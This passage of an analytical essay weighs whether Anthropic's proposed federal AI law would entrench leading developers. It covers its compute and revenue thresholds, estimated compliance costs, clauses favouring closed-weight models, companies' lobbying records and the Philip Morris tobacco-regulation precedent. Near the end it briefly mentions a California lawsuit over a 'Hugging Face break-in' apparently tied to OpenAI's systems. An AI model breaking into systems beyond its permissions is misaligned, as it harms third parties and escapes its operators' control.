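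A pause among the three leaders would, by itself, give everyone else time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if a law also held back the companies behind them, so Ferguson has good reason to look at the two requests together. In August he had described competition among AI model developers as healthy and worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Whether Anthropic's proposed law would damage that competition depends largely on which companies it covers.

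### Who Anthropic's proposal would cover

The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal, 10^25 operations, exempts few serious competitors. At the 2024 training costs that Lindsey cites, a run of that size would cost roughly $15 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Nearly all the protection for small companies comes from the financial thresholds, which are $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

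There is no official list of the companies the proposal would cover, but a rough count is about ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all be covered. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia probably would be too, because each develops its own models and has a huge research budget. The proposal might also reach a few foreign companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, if an American agency could enforce it against them. Most of these companies are richer than Anthropic was two years ago.

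Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". In the same August 2026 post, which The Code reproduces, he said that SB 53 and even SB 1047 completely exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training. He had earlier said that SB 53 was written to exempt any company with revenue below $500 million. This is slightly wrong, because smaller frontier developers still have a few duties, though they face no fines.

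Anthropic has also made its proposed exemption more generous. In July 2025 it suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025), and it has since raised that figure fivefold. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have had little reason to do this, although Anthropic may simply have copied the threshold that California adopted in the meantime.

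The exemption for start-ups could fail because of the spending threshold. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones could meet the thresholds, because building a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded, raised about $2 billion in 2025 when it had barely any products. A company like that could fall under the law by spending $1 billion a year on research before it earned much revenue. It would still be a very unusual start-up, and its models could be as dangerous as Anthropic's.

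### What complying would cost

Neither Anthropic nor its critics have published an estimate of the cost of complying. The duties include testing for four risks, a public risk report every six months, an outside evaluation and a security programme. If a company just over the revenue threshold hired 30 people at $500,000 each to meet them and paid an evaluator $5 million, it would spend $20 million, or about 4% of its revenue.

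In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. If it spent $100 million, five times as much as the smaller company, that would be about 0.15% of its revenue, and the smaller company's burden would be roughly 26 times heavier as a share of revenue. These are guesses, but the difference would remain large under most reasonable assumptions, because a safety test costs about the same however many customers a model has.

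So Stigler's theory describes the companies just above the line quite well, but not those below it, who pay nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that only rich companies could afford independent testing, but this proposal wouldn't require it of any others. A cost of four per cent is also unlikely to decide whether a company can compete at the frontier, where computing power costs far more.

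The cost of compliance would be harder to justify if the rules missed the real dangers. Amodei says that under Anthropic's own voluntary policy, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic could survive a law with the same problem much more easily than a company with $500 million in revenue.

### The clauses that would help Anthropic

Sacks's accusation is more persuasive when the rivals are large companies that publish their models' weights. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights secret. Its proposal would let an agency act when models pose a significant risk "even taking active safeguards into account". Anthropic can monitor its users and block the dangerous ones, but a company that has published its weights can't, and its users can remove the model's safeguards. A strict regulator might therefore pass Anthropic's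 model and reject an equally capable one with published weights. Start-ups that build on free models would then lose them, even though the law exempted the start-ups themselves.

That difference in treatment could be justified, since published weights are harder to control. Amodei says the rules should leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks. He also conceded in his August post that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributed this to its need for computing power, not to regulation, as Ma reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026).

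Another clause would create channels for developers to tell the agency, and each other, about "distillation attacks". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is one way for competitors that are behind to catch up. Anthropic has a safety argument for the clause, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also has an obvious commercial interest.

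Other clauses would work against Anthropic. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and complying with the law would not protect it from lawsuits. Congress could override state laws only by passing something at least as strong as the proposal. Carpenter and Moss would also want proof of intent and of an effect on policy. Nobody has produced a document showing that Anthropic wants to exclude rivals, and Congress hasn't adopted the proposal.

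The idea behind part of it also predates the business it might protect. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a new regulatory system because governments were too slow and short of money to keep up with AI. Clark worked at OpenAI then, and neither Anthropic nor ChatGPT existed.

### General statements and actual bills

| Company | What it has asked for in general | What it did on particular bills |
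|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency, then a federal framework based on state laws | Sought looser terms in the EU's AI Act, opposed SB 1047, and backed an Illinois bill limiting liability for some extreme disasters |
| Google | An industry-funded standards body (Hassabis) | Asked EU negotiators to reject a top tier of models with outside audits |
| Microsoft | A decision on when outside evaluators must approve a model | Asked the EU to delete references to independent experts |
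| Anthropic | A federal agency able to block releases | Asked for cuts to SB 1047, then gave it qualified support, and backed the California, New York and Illinois laws that passed |

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for less regulation when a legislature was considering a specific text. Their EU requests date from 2022 and 2023, so they may have changed their minds since. But they tried to weaken the heaviest duties proposed, which would be odd if they wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Their record fits corrosive capture better. Anthropic is the exception, and the only one of the four that Sacks regularly accuses.

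### Philip Morris and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

The closest precedent for a company lobbying for its own regulator is Philip Morris, which supported the 2009 Act that gave the FDA power over cigarettes. It had about half of the American market, and rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The American Conservative argues that the limits on free samples, branded merchandise and billboards removed the tools a newcomer would need. Billboards are a poor example, because the big companies had already given them up in the 1998 settlement.

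The exemption for brands already on sale was a more effective barrier, and it suited the company with the best-selling one.

Philip Morris held about half of the cigarette market in the late 1990s and kept roughly that share for about a decade after the Act, before slipping to about 46% by 2024. The Act therefore didn't visibly increase its share, although it may have helped to preserve it. Total cigarette sales fell by about 40% between 2009 and 2022.

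The Act also did not keep newcomers out of e-cigarettes. Juul grew quickly while the FDA delayed enforcing the approval rule, and in 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of it. The investment lost almost all its value. When approvals are scarce, a rich company can buy a business that has one, as Altria did in 2023 when it paid about $2.75 billion for NJOY, one of the few e-cigarette makers with FDA authorization.

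Carpenter and Moss would probably call this weak capture at most. Philip Morris got a law it could accept, but the law also brought cigarettes under a regulator's authority after a century outside it. Anthropic's proposal lacks the clause that helped Marlboro most, special treatment for products already on sale. It would cover existing models and let the agency restrict them in extreme cases.

### Denying the danger and publicising it

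AI executives publicise the dangers of their product, whereas cigarette makers denied theirs. Kayser-Bril regards this publicity as a new method with the same purpose as the denials. He cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Musk and other executives signed and then ignored. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign that letter, so they broke no promise by continuing development. Two months later they did sign a statement on extinction risk, which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated that September.

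He thinks such warnings helped the industry to weaken the AI Act. But the Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and the final Act places heavy rules on the most capable ones. The 2026 amendments fit his argument better, since they delayed the rules on uses such as hiring but did not change the duties on catastrophic risk. In the United States, SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal both leave out most everyday harms, though states have passed separate laws on some of these harms.

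The difference from tobacco matters because denial was central to the fraud that Kessler found. Warnings can also cost a company money. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding opposition to data centres. Warnings can make a company harder to defend in court too. California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable, which is difficult to dispute for an industry that has spent years predicting such accidents.

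AI companies behave more like the cigarette makers when responding to harm that has already happened. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, says OpenAI's claims that it didn't intend break-ins or suicides are what people say to avoid responsibility. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, objects that executives talk as if no existing law applied to them, although product liability and other laws do. A company can sincerely warn about future harm and still use its calls for new laws to distract from those that already apply.

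Scientists with no AI company to protect, including Russell, give similar warnings, so the industry didn't invent them. A company's proposals for dealing with the danger are more revealing than the strength of its warnings. Anthropic's proposal would let an agency block Anthropic's own models, but the September 2026 accord, which Anthropic also signed, contains no government oversight.
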